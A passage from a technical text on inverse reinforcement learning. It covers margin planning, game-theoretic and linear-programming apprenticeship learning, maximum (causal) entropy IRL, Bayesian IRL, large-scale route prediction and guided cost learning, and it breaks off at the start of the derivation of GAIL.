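The expert's route must earn slightly more reward than a near copy and much more than a completely different route. The slack $\zeta_i \ge 0$ allows violations of these margins but adds a penalty for them. The zero reward no longer fits without penalty, because it gives every route the same score. Like Ng and Russell's programme, the method has to limit the size of the reward, which it does by penalising large weights.

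Since the slack only has to cover the worst violation, the whole problem reduces to minimising one function of $w$. In its simplest form this is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_\pi\big(w\cdot\mu_i(\pi)+L_i(\pi)\big)-w\cdot\mu_i(\pi_E)\Big].$$

The maximum is over an enormous number of routes, but the loss, like the reward, is a sum over the cells of a route. An ordinary planner can therefore find the maximum if every cell off the expert's route carries a bonus. This loss-augmented planner returns $\pi_i^*$, the route that best combines a high reward with a large difference from the expert's route.

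The function is convex but has kinks where the best rival changes, so Ratliff and colleagues used a subgradient, which stands in for the gradient at such points. Each step is

$$w\;\leftarrow\; w-\alpha\Big[\lambda w+\frac1n\sum_i\big(\mu_i(\pi_i^*)-\mu_i(\pi_E)\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The update lowers the weights of features that the rival collects more of, and raises those that the expert collects more of.

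Suppose a driver always picks the right lane, and the loss is 1 for the middle lane and 2 for the left. With all weights at zero, the loss-augmented rewards for left, middle and right are (2, 1, 0), and the planner goes left. If we ignore $\lambda$, a step of size 0.5 gives weights (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The planner goes left again, and the next step gives (−1, 0, 1). All three augmented rewards are now 1, so every margin holds exactly. The weights (−1, 0, 1) are the smallest that satisfy the margins.

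However, the value of 0 for the middle lane comes entirely from the chosen loss, since the driver's trips show only that the right lane is best. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, proved that an expert's behaviour can conceal large differences between the options the expert avoids. They proposed adding demonstrations from less skilled people, ranked by ability.

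The weights quickly approach a neighbourhood of the optimum with a small constant step size, and converge more slowly to the optimum itself if the steps shrink like $1/t$. The method can also learn from one map at a time, planning a route and then receiving the correct one. If some fixed weights achieve every margin, the total loss over $n$ maps grows no faster than $\sqrt{n\ln n}$, so the average loss per map tends to zero. This bound does not depend on the size of the maps.

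### Routes on roads and under trees

In the first experiment of 2006, Ratliff and colleagues took the features from a single overhead satellite image, which they sorted into five colour classes and smoothed to indicate what lay nearby. They trained the learner on one example route and tested it on a separate region. The learner kept to roads after training on a route that followed a road, and planned routes through trees after training on one hidden among trees. The planner was A\*, a fast search algorithm that needs positive costs.

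A second experiment used laser data from a helicopter. On new ground, the learned routes often matched the expert's, and where they differed they still tended to follow roads rather than grass and avoided buildings. Ratliff and colleagues compared the method with a classifier that predicted the expert's next move correctly 70 to 85% of the time. Its routes were poor, as the earlier analysis of accumulating errors would suggest. They also had a trainer who knew the planner well, and had already seen the cost maps from margin planning, label regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting routes were still significantly worse than the learned ones. A cost map can look right and still lead to a bad route because the planner chooses routes by their total cost over many cells.

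With margin planning, Ratliff and colleagues wanted only to plan routes as the expert would on maps the expert had never seen. They did not assume that the expert had a true reward, and their method, unlike feature matching, is not designed to do well under every linear reward. It still depends on having the right features. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) extended it with boosting, which adds new features during training.

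### When no reward makes the expert best

The earlier driver takes the left lane on one trip in ten, the middle on two and the right on seven. If each trip is a separate example, with the number of lanes between the planned and the recorded lane as its loss, the right-lane trips require the right lane's reward to exceed the left's by 2. The left-lane trip requires the opposite, so some slack is unavoidable. With the objective above and $\lambda$ no larger than 0.4, the best compromise is again (−1, 0, 1), the same reward as for a driver who always goes right. The three minority trips count as violations and do not affect the learned behaviour.

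Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens often, either because people are imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something that influenced them. They tested several methods on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. On average, the route that margin planning predicted shared 75.3% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 78.8% for the route predicted by their own method, which allows for noisy choices.

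### A game between policy and reward

Margin planning asks which reward makes the expert look best against the alternatives. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the uncertainty about the reward into a two-player game. The learner chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent chooses the reward weights. The opponent's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The learner wants to maximise its advantage over the expert and the opponent wants to minimise it:

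$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\ge0,\;\sum_i w_i=1}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

For a fixed policy, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner trails the expert most. On the three-lane road, the learner's frequencies minus the expert's are (0.2, 0.2, −0.4), so the opponent puts all the weight on the right lane and the learner scores −0.4. The value $v^*$ cannot be negative, because the learner could always play the expert's policy.

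*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) notes that Abbeel and Ng's method differs in its set of permitted weights, usually the ball of vectors of length at most 1. Because this ball contains the negative of every vector in it, an opponent choosing weights from it will penalise any departure from the expert, in either direction. The learner's only optimal play is therefore to match the expert.

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, far too many to write down. Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that never needs the full table:

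1. Give all $k$ features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy $\pi_t$ for the reward with the current weights, and compute its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each weight $w_i$ by $\beta^{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i(\pi_t)-\mu_{E,i})/4}$, where $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. After $T$ rounds, return the mixture that gives each round's policy equal probability.

Since $\beta$ is below 1, a feature loses weight when the policy collects more of it than the expert does, and gains weight when the policy collects less.

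The guarantee takes two observations. In every round the learner responds optimally to the current weights, so its score is at least $v^*$. The opponent's updates have low regret, in the sense used for DAgger: over the $T$ rounds, no single fixed choice of weights would have held the learner to a much lower average score. The mixture therefore scores at least $v^*$, minus a small error, against any weights, including the true ones:

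$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi_E)+v^*-\epsilon.$$

Syed and Schapire's theorem requires a number of rounds of order $\ln k/\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bound grows like $k\ln k$. The constants matter for small problems. With 15 features and a tolerance of 10% of the maximum return, Syed and Schapire's theorem requires about 11,000 rounds if the other approximation errors are negligible, which is no better than Abbeel and Ng's bound. With 1,000 features, it requires about 28,000 rounds, compared with about 1.15 million under Abbeel and Ng's bound.

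### How the learner can beat the expert

A game value above zero means that some policy beats the expert under every permitted reward. No policy can do this when there is one feature per lane, because the frequencies sum to 1, so a policy that uses one lane more than the expert does must use another less. The best score is therefore 0, and the learner reaches it only by matching the expert's frequencies.

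Suppose the designer knows that lanes further to the right are never worse. Two features express this: "not in the left lane" and "in the right lane". Any non-negative weights on them give a reward that never falls from left to right. The expert averages 0.9 and 0.7 on these features, while "always right" gets 1 on both, so it beats the expert by at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method, which does not use the signs of the weights, would still reproduce the expert's averages.

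The improvement comes from knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. If the designer is unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend including both it and its negative. Doing so for every feature forces $v^*$ back to zero, and the learner mimics the expert again.

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator with features that rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, causing 1.1 per second. The 2004 projection method copied this rate, while the game-playing learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and kept leaving the road. The projection method copied all of this behaviour. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It did the same when they removed the expert by setting $\mu_E=0$,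 so when the expert was this bad, the demonstrations had no visible effect and the features determined the learner's behaviour.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, show that the guarantee can fail if the expert sees something the learner cannot. In their example, the learner has drone footage of a highway that does not show the brake lights of the car in front. That car slows half the time and the driver behind it always reacts correctly, so in the recordings both accelerating and not accelerating always turn out well. Any policy therefore appears to match the expert, but one that always accelerates is right only half the time and earns half the expert's reward. Their remedy uses a diagram of which variables affect which, and restricts the learner to policies whose effects it can calculate from the recordings.

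### One linear programme over occupancy measures

The opponent's best reply is always a single feature, so the learner's goal is to make its smallest advantage over the expert as large as possible. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, noticed that this is a linear programme if the variable is the occupancy measure instead of the policy. In normalised form, with $p_0$ the distribution of starting states, it is

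$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{B,\,\rho}\quad & B\\
\text{subject to}\quad & B\le\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,\phi_i(s,a)\quad\text{for each feature } i,\\
&\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for each state } s,\\
&\rho(s,a)\ge0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first set of constraints makes $B$ a lower bound on the learner's advantage in every feature. The other constraints are the flow equations that every valid occupancy measure satisfies. The learner solves the programme once and recovers a single policy from $\rho$, so it doesn't need to mix earlier policies. The guaranteed advantage in value is $B/(1-\gamma)$.

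The reward weights are now the multipliers on the feature constraints rather than variables. Each multiplier is the rate at which $B$ would change if the expert's average for that feature changed. When the constraint on a feature is slack, its multiplier is zero, so the opponent gives that feature no weight.

On a 48 × 48 grid with a separate feature for every cell, the linear programme took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of multiplicative weights took more than 1,100 seconds. On a 256 × 256 grid with 64 features, the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds, respectively. Syed and colleagues gave the algorithms the exact feature values of an optimal expert.

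With suboptimal experts the slower method did better. In a driving simulator, each of three experts was best at one of speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road, and mediocre at the other two. Syed and colleagues scored the learned policies on 10,000 randomly drawn sets of reward weights:

| Expert's speciality | Expert | Linear programme | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
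| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods have the same guarantee, but the linear programme may return any policy with the largest worst-case advantage. On the three-lane road with the two ordered features, that advantage is $B=0.1$. "Always right" achieves it, but so does taking the middle lane on 20% of trips and the right lane on the rest, since the advantage in the "not left" feature is 0.1 either way. Multiplicative weights always keeps some weight on the right-lane feature, so its best response in every round is "always right".

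*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) criticises the assumption that every weight is positive, because the designer must then encode in each feature whether it is good or bad. The paper gives a version of the programme that allows weights of either sign, which needs less prior knowledge but loses the advantage of knowing the signs.

The programme also needs known dynamics and a variable for every state-action pair, which rules out states such as camera images. The later *Online Apprenticeship Learning* keeps the game but lets the learner discover the dynamics by acting, and some of its experiments use neural networks to represent the opponent's reward.

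## Treating the expert as noisily optimal

If a driver takes the right lane on seven trips in ten, margin planning treats the driver as preferring the right lane and the other three trips as departures from that preference. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses those three trips as evidence of how strong the preference is. It assumes that trajectories with higher reward are more likely, but that every trajectory has a nonzero probability.

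### Choosing among the distributions that match

The starting point is Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's features on average. Let $\phi(\tau)=\sum_t\phi(s_t)$ be the total features along a trajectory $\tau$, with no discount because each trip ends at a destination. The learner must assign each trajectory a probability $P(\tau)$ such that $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)=\mu_E$.

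Many distributions usually satisfy this. Suppose the three-lane road has a single feature, worth 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The expert's frequencies of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) then give an average of 0.8, but so do all of these:

| Frequencies of left, middle, right | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.802 |
| 0.082, 0.236, 0.682 | 0.807 |

Entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The first row describes a driver who never uses the middle lane, although an average of 0.8 gives no reason to assume this. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the most entropy, following a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Any other matching distribution adds a preference that the features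 do not imply.

To find it, attach multipliers $w$ to the feature constraints and $\lambda$ to the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P(\tau)-1+w\cdot\phi(\tau)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau)=\frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\quad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau}e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}.$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e\approx2.72$ times as likely. The last row of the table gives the solution for the single feature, $w\approx2.12$, which makes each lane 2.89 times as likely as the lane to its left.

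With a separate feature for each lane, only the expert's lane frequencies match the expert's features. The recovered reward is their logarithm, $\ln(0.1, 0.2, 0.7) \approx (-2.30, -1.61, -0.36)$, plus any constant. Margin planning returned (−1, 0, 1) for this driver, and its value for the middle lane came from the chosen loss. Here the frequencies determine both the differences between lanes and the scale, since doubling the reward would predict the right lane on 91% of trips instead of 70%. If the driver never took the left lane in the recordings, that lane's reward would be $\ln 0=-\infty$, which is one reason to penalise large weights.

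### The gradient is the gap in features

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $L(w)=w\cdot\mu_E-\ln Z(w)$. Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives the average of $\phi(\tau)$ under the model, which is the learner's feature expectations $\mu_w$. Hence

$$\nabla L(w)=\mu_E-\mu_w.$$

Abbeel and Ng used a difference of this kind as the reward itself, but here it gives the direction in which to change the reward. With all weights at zero, the model's expected share of time in each lane is one third, so the first step is proportional to (−0.23, −0.13, 0.37). When actions have deterministic outcomes, $L$ is concave, so every local maximum is global. At the maximum the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies, and the learner gets one stochastic policy instead of a mixture of policies.

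Maximising this likelihood also minimises a divergence. If $P_E$ is the expert's distribution over trajectories, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_E\,\|\,P_w)=\sum_\tau P_E(\tau)\ln P_E(\tau)-\sum_\tau P_E(\tau)\ln P_w(\tau).$$

The first sum does not depend on $w$, and the second is the expected log-likelihood. The divergence is in the forward direction, with the expert's distribution first. Behavioural cloning with log loss minimises the same kind of divergence, but it can fit the actions in each state separately, whereas maximum entropy IRL has to account for the choices in every state with a few reward weights.

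### The backward and forward passes

Adding up all trajectories one by one is hopeless, because their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming. Let $Z(s)$ be the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all ways of continuing from $s$ to the destination, where $Z=1$. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$Z(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}Z(s'),\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a Z(s,a),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{Z(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

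The backward pass applies these equations repeatedly, spreading values outwards from the destination. The forward pass then starts at the origin and follows the resulting policy:

$$D_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Summing $D_t(s)$ over time gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is an occupancy measure without discounting or normalisation. Multiplying these visit counts by the features gives $\mu_w$. The learner then takes a gradient step and repeats both passes.

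Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. If we set the common reward to zero, the backward pass gives $Z=2$ at the end of the shared road and $Z=1$ at the end of the other first road. The driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3. The Boltzmann model from the discussion of imperfect experts compares actions only by their best continuations. It gives each first road probability 1/2, so the two routes that share a road get 1/4 each.

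Ziebart and colleagues regarded giving equal probability to routes with equal reward as an advantage. But if a road planner splits one of two equally rewarding roads into two nearly identical carriageways, that road's predicted share of traffic rises from a half to two thirds, even if drivers regard the carriageways as a single option.

### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The 2008 taxi study covered 25 drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the count of hard left turns. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips, discarded the shortest and noisiest, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. To save time, they compared each route only with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives.

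The maximum entropy model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven in 53.0% of test trips, compared with 50.8% for the best version of the Boltzmann model, 46.6% for margin planning and 43.1% for the fastest route. It also gave the actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the Boltzmann model did, on geometric average. The improvement in matching routes is modest, but a model that gives probabilities can answer more questions. For example, it can guess where a driver is heading by comparing how likely the route so far would be for each destination.

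*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reports that the share of trips matched at 90% rose to 61.0% once the model included the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion. Models that predicted each turn from the goal or the preceding roads reached about 30%.

### When the driver cannot choose the outcome

The derivation assumed that each action has a certain outcome. For random dynamics, the 2008 paper multiplied each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Writing $V=\ln Z$, its backward pass becomes

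$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

Suppose a driver can take a main road worth 0 or a mountain pass that is equally likely to be open, and worth 2, or blocked, and worth −10. The pass is worth −4 on average, but the formula above gives it a value of $\ln(0.5e^{2}+0.5e^{-10})\approx1.31$, so the model predicts that the driver takes it 79% of the time. In effect, the model lets the driver choose for the pass to be open and subtracts $\ln 2\approx0.69$ from the reward. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, called this interpretation "disconcerting".

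The cause is that an entropy over whole trajectories mixes the uncertainty in the driver's choices with the uncertainty in the weather. Their correction maximises causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the driver has seen by then:

$$\sum_t H\big(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}\big).$$

With the same feature constraints, the solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

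$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The value of an action now uses an ordinary average over its possible outcomes, so the pass is worth −4 and the driver takes it 1.8% of the time. In a discounted problem, $\gamma$ multiplies the average. Replacing the logarithm of the sum in $V$ with a maximum gives the standard equations for an optimal policy, which is why these equations are called "soft". If outcomes are certain, the soft equations reduce to the 2008 backward pass. The likelihood gradient is still $\mu_E-\mu_w$.

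The 2010 paper also proved that the causal entropy policy minimises a forecaster's worst-case log loss when the forecaster knows only the dynamics and the expert's average features, and an adversary may pick any behaviour consistent with them. The older treatment of random dynamics has no such guarantee. In tests with three agents chasing and evading each other on a small grid, where attempted moves often failed, the corrected model predicted actions consistently better than the older one.

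Ziebart and colleagues also tried the method on five imperfect recordings of a simulated helicopter hovering. Margin planning did badly because no cost function made the recorded flight optimal. The causal entropy method learned a cost function whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. With quadratic costs this is guaranteed in expectation, because removing the noise from the learned policy cannot raise its cost.

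### The same equations in econometrics

Economists reached these equations by assuming that people make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the approach to Rust's 1987 work, which extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences. In a dynamic discrete choice model, taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a person a reward of $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The person sees the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ before choosing and always takes the best action. The choice looks random to the researcher, who never sees the shock.

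If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},\qquad V(s)=\sigma\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}.$$

For $\sigma=1$ these are the soft Bellman equations. The entropy term is the average value of the shocks that people collect by choosing well. When a person picks action $a$, the shock averages $-\sigma\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, so it is larger on average for actions chosen less often. On the three-lane road, for example, the driver rarely goes left, and does so only when the shock for that action is favourable enough. The average shocks there are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.36, which exactly cancel the recovered rewards of −2.30, −1.61 and −0.36.

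This driver's recordings would look the same as those of a driver who goes left by mistake. The difference matters to anyone acting on the driver's behalf. A car that always kept right would correct the second driver's mistakes, but it would prevent the first from going left for a good reason, perhaps to take an exit that the features do not record.

Rawat and Rust also point out that the reward $r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ exactly reproduces any policy $\pi$, with $V=0$ everywhere. The three-lane answer is the simplest case. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the reward is right, and predictions from it can fail if the dynamics change. Economists care about such changes because they use these models to forecast responses to new laws. One group estimated Danish households' preferences for cars under a high tax on new ones, then calculated what would happen if that tax fell and the fuel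 tax rose.

Their standard estimation method, like maximum entropy IRL, solves the decision problem again for every trial reward. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a method that needs less computation. It first estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each state. When the reward is linear in known features, it can compute the features that follow each action under this estimated policy just once, then fit the weights without further planning. The weights are somewhat less precise, because noise in the estimated choice frequencies carries over to them.

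### A distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns a single reward, however few demonstrations there are. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead start with a prior probability $p(R)$ for every reward function and update it with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(R\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;p(R)\prod_i \pi_R(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the Boltzmann model's policy for the reward $R$, and $\beta$ represents confidence in the expert's skill. Suppose a driver chooses between two lanes once per trip and takes the right lane on eight trips out of ten. With a flat prior and $\beta=1$, there is a 95% chance that the right lane is worth between 0.07 and 3.5 more than the left. If the driver takes the right lane on 800 trips out of 1,000, the range narrows to 1.23–1.54. Even with more data, the range still depends on $\beta$, since doubling $\beta$ halves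 both ends.

The learner can act by planning for the average reward under the posterior. This policy minimises the expected loss in value, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's linear programme finds the most probable reward when the expert is optimal and the prior favours rewards near zero. But the posterior often has several peaks, and the highest may then be a poor summary of it.

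Their sampler, PolicyWalk, explores the posterior by moving between neighbouring reward functions on a grid. It always accepts a move to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. A small change in the reward seldom changes the best policy much, so the sampler adjusts the previous policy instead of planning from scratch. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies substantially closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The experts were a partly trained learner and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither met the older algorithm's assumption that the expert is optimal.

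Ziebart and colleagues objected that finding the most probable reward under the Boltzmann model is not a convex problem, so the search can stop at a local maximum. Sampling the whole posterior is slow because each step takes a lot of computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler that needs much less computation per step. It scaled better than PolicyWalk and also worked with continuous states, where it described the posterior better than the previous leading method.

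### Routes for the whole world

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared these approaches on a far larger road network, with 200 million states and 110 million training routes. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. A reward suited the task better than a policy, because a policy has to take the destination into account at every junction. Once the reward of each road segment is in a database, an ordinary search can find the best route to any destination.

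The table gives the percentage of driving routes in nine test areas that each method predicted exactly. The richer reward combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment.

| Method | Linear reward | Richer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | |
| Margin planning | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL, most probable reward | 45.2 | 49.9 |
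| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon inverse planning | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The richer reward added about five points to each of the probabilistic methods, while the choice among them changed the result by less than half a point. The last row shows a new method, which assumes that drivers weigh all routes for the next $H$ steps and follow the single best route after that. With $H=0$ it is margin planning, with $H=1$ it is the Boltzmann model, and with unlimited $H$ it is maximum entropy IRL. The most accurate setting was $H=10$, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggested that people may plan this way, comparing many routes nearby and approximating further ahead.

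The worldwide driving model has 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It predicted 49.6% of routes exactly, against 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers, in the test areas only, the gain was about 24%. Some of the learned reward does not reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large bonus for driving through it. The bonus improves the directions by compensating for the map error, but it would mislead anyone who read the reward as a record of what drivers like.

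Maximum entropy IRL was also unstable when the costs of roads became small. Suppose every segment leads to three others and each costs $c$. The number of routes with $n$ segments grows like $3^n$, while the weight of each shrinks like $e^{-cn}$, so the sum $Z$ is finite only if $c$ exceeds $\ln 3\approx1.10$. Below that, the combined weight of longer and longer detours grows without limit. Barnes and colleagues proved the general condition and managed the problem by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully.

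### Estimating the normalising constant with a policy

A road map at least lists every state and says where each turn leads. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, handling objects of unknown weight and friction, no backward pass can compute $Z$. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from samples. If trajectories come from a distribution $q$ with known probabilities, then

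$$Z=\sum_\tau e^{r(\tau)}\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for how often each trajectory turns up. With $w_j$ for the terms of this sum and $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward, which may be a neural network, the likelihood gradient is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta r(\tau_i^{E})-\frac{\sum_j w_j\nabla_\theta r(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

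This is again the expert's average minus the learner's. The estimate depends heavily on $q$. On the three-lane road, the reward $\ln(0.1,0.2,0.7)$ gives $Z=1$. If $q$ picks the right lane only 1% of the time and the other two equally often, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples will miss the right lane, which makes the estimate of $Z$ about 0.3. If $q$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, every term equals $Z$, so one sample is enough.

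That ideal $q$ is the maximum entropy policy for the current reward, so Finn and colleagues trained a policy to approach it:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the trajectories to the earlier samples.
2. Update the reward with the gradient above.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, with a limit on how far it may change, and repeat.

Earlier methods solved the whole planning problem after each change to the reward. This method only improves the policy by a small step each time. It needs no model of the dynamics in advance, because it fits simple local models to its own samples. The team had to add demonstrations to each small batch of samples, since otherwise the reward of the demonstrations could grow without limit. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a trajectory or failed to rise steadily towards the goal.

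They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A hand-written cost function had produced a fast, rough movement that cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. The baseline, relative entropy IRL, also estimates $Z$ from samples but does not adapt $q$.

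| Task and reward model | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simple quadratic cost | 0% | 0% | |

The last column shows whether the reward is useful by itself. It was for the dish task, but in the pouring task a new policy trained on it succeeded only about a third of the time. Finn and colleagues explained that the learned reward describes the task only near the trajectories used to train it, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. Discarding it gives up the main advantage of IRL over cloning, a reward that carries over to new conditions. The method then amounts to training a policy against a reward that keeps changing to distinguish the policy from the expert, which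 is mathematically equivalent to a form of adversarial training.

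## A classifier as the reward

In guided cost learning's pouring task, only the learned policy was worth keeping, not the reward. Ho and Ermon asked which policy results from running maximum causal entropy IRL and then training on the reward it returns, and whether a learner could find that policy directly. To find it directly, they proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which computes the reward from a classifier that distinguishes the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's.

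### A penalty on rewards becomes a distance between behaviours

Ho and Ermon allowed the reward to be any function of state and action. With so much freedom, IRL would overfit a finite set of demonstrations, so they added a convex penalty $\psi(r)$, called a regulariser, which makes some rewards more expensive than others. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the IRL problem is

$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\;\Big[-H(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big],$$

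where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. The inner problem is reinforcement learning: it finds the policy with the most reward plus entropy. The outer problem looks for the reward under which the expert compares best with that policy, after subtracting the penalty.

The bracket is strictly convex in the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$, because the reward term is linear and the negative entropy is strictly convex. It is also concave in $r$. Under these conditions the maximum and minimum can trade places, so we can fix the policy and solve for the reward first. IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that solves

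$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The convex conjugate $\psi^*$ of the reward penalty $\psi$ is always convex, so choosing a penalty means choosing how to measure the gap between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. The learner can minimise that gap without completing IRL first.

### Three penalties

If $\psi$ is constant, every reward is equally acceptable. Wherever $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ differ, a large enough reward makes $\psi^*$ as large as we like, so the learner has to match the expert exactly. The reward values are the multipliers on the constraints $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)$. Exact matching is useless in a large environment, because a few recordings miss most state-action pairs and the learner would be forbidden from ever visiting them.

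The second penalty is zero for rewards in a chosen class and infinite for all others. For linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, $\psi^*$ is the length of the gap between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng minimised. For non-negative weights that sum to 1, it is the learner's largest shortfall in any one feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Such methods scale well but only detect differences that the features capture.

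Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any reward that is positive everywhere:

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[r(s,a)-\ln\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\big].$$

It is large when the expert's own state-action pairs earn almost nothing. Substituting it into $\psi^*$ cancels the terms $\rho_E\,r$ and leaves $\sum[\rho_E\ln(1-e^{-r})-\rho_\pi r]$ to maximise. Now write $D=1-e^{-r}$, which lies between 0 and 1, so that $r=-\ln(1-D)$:

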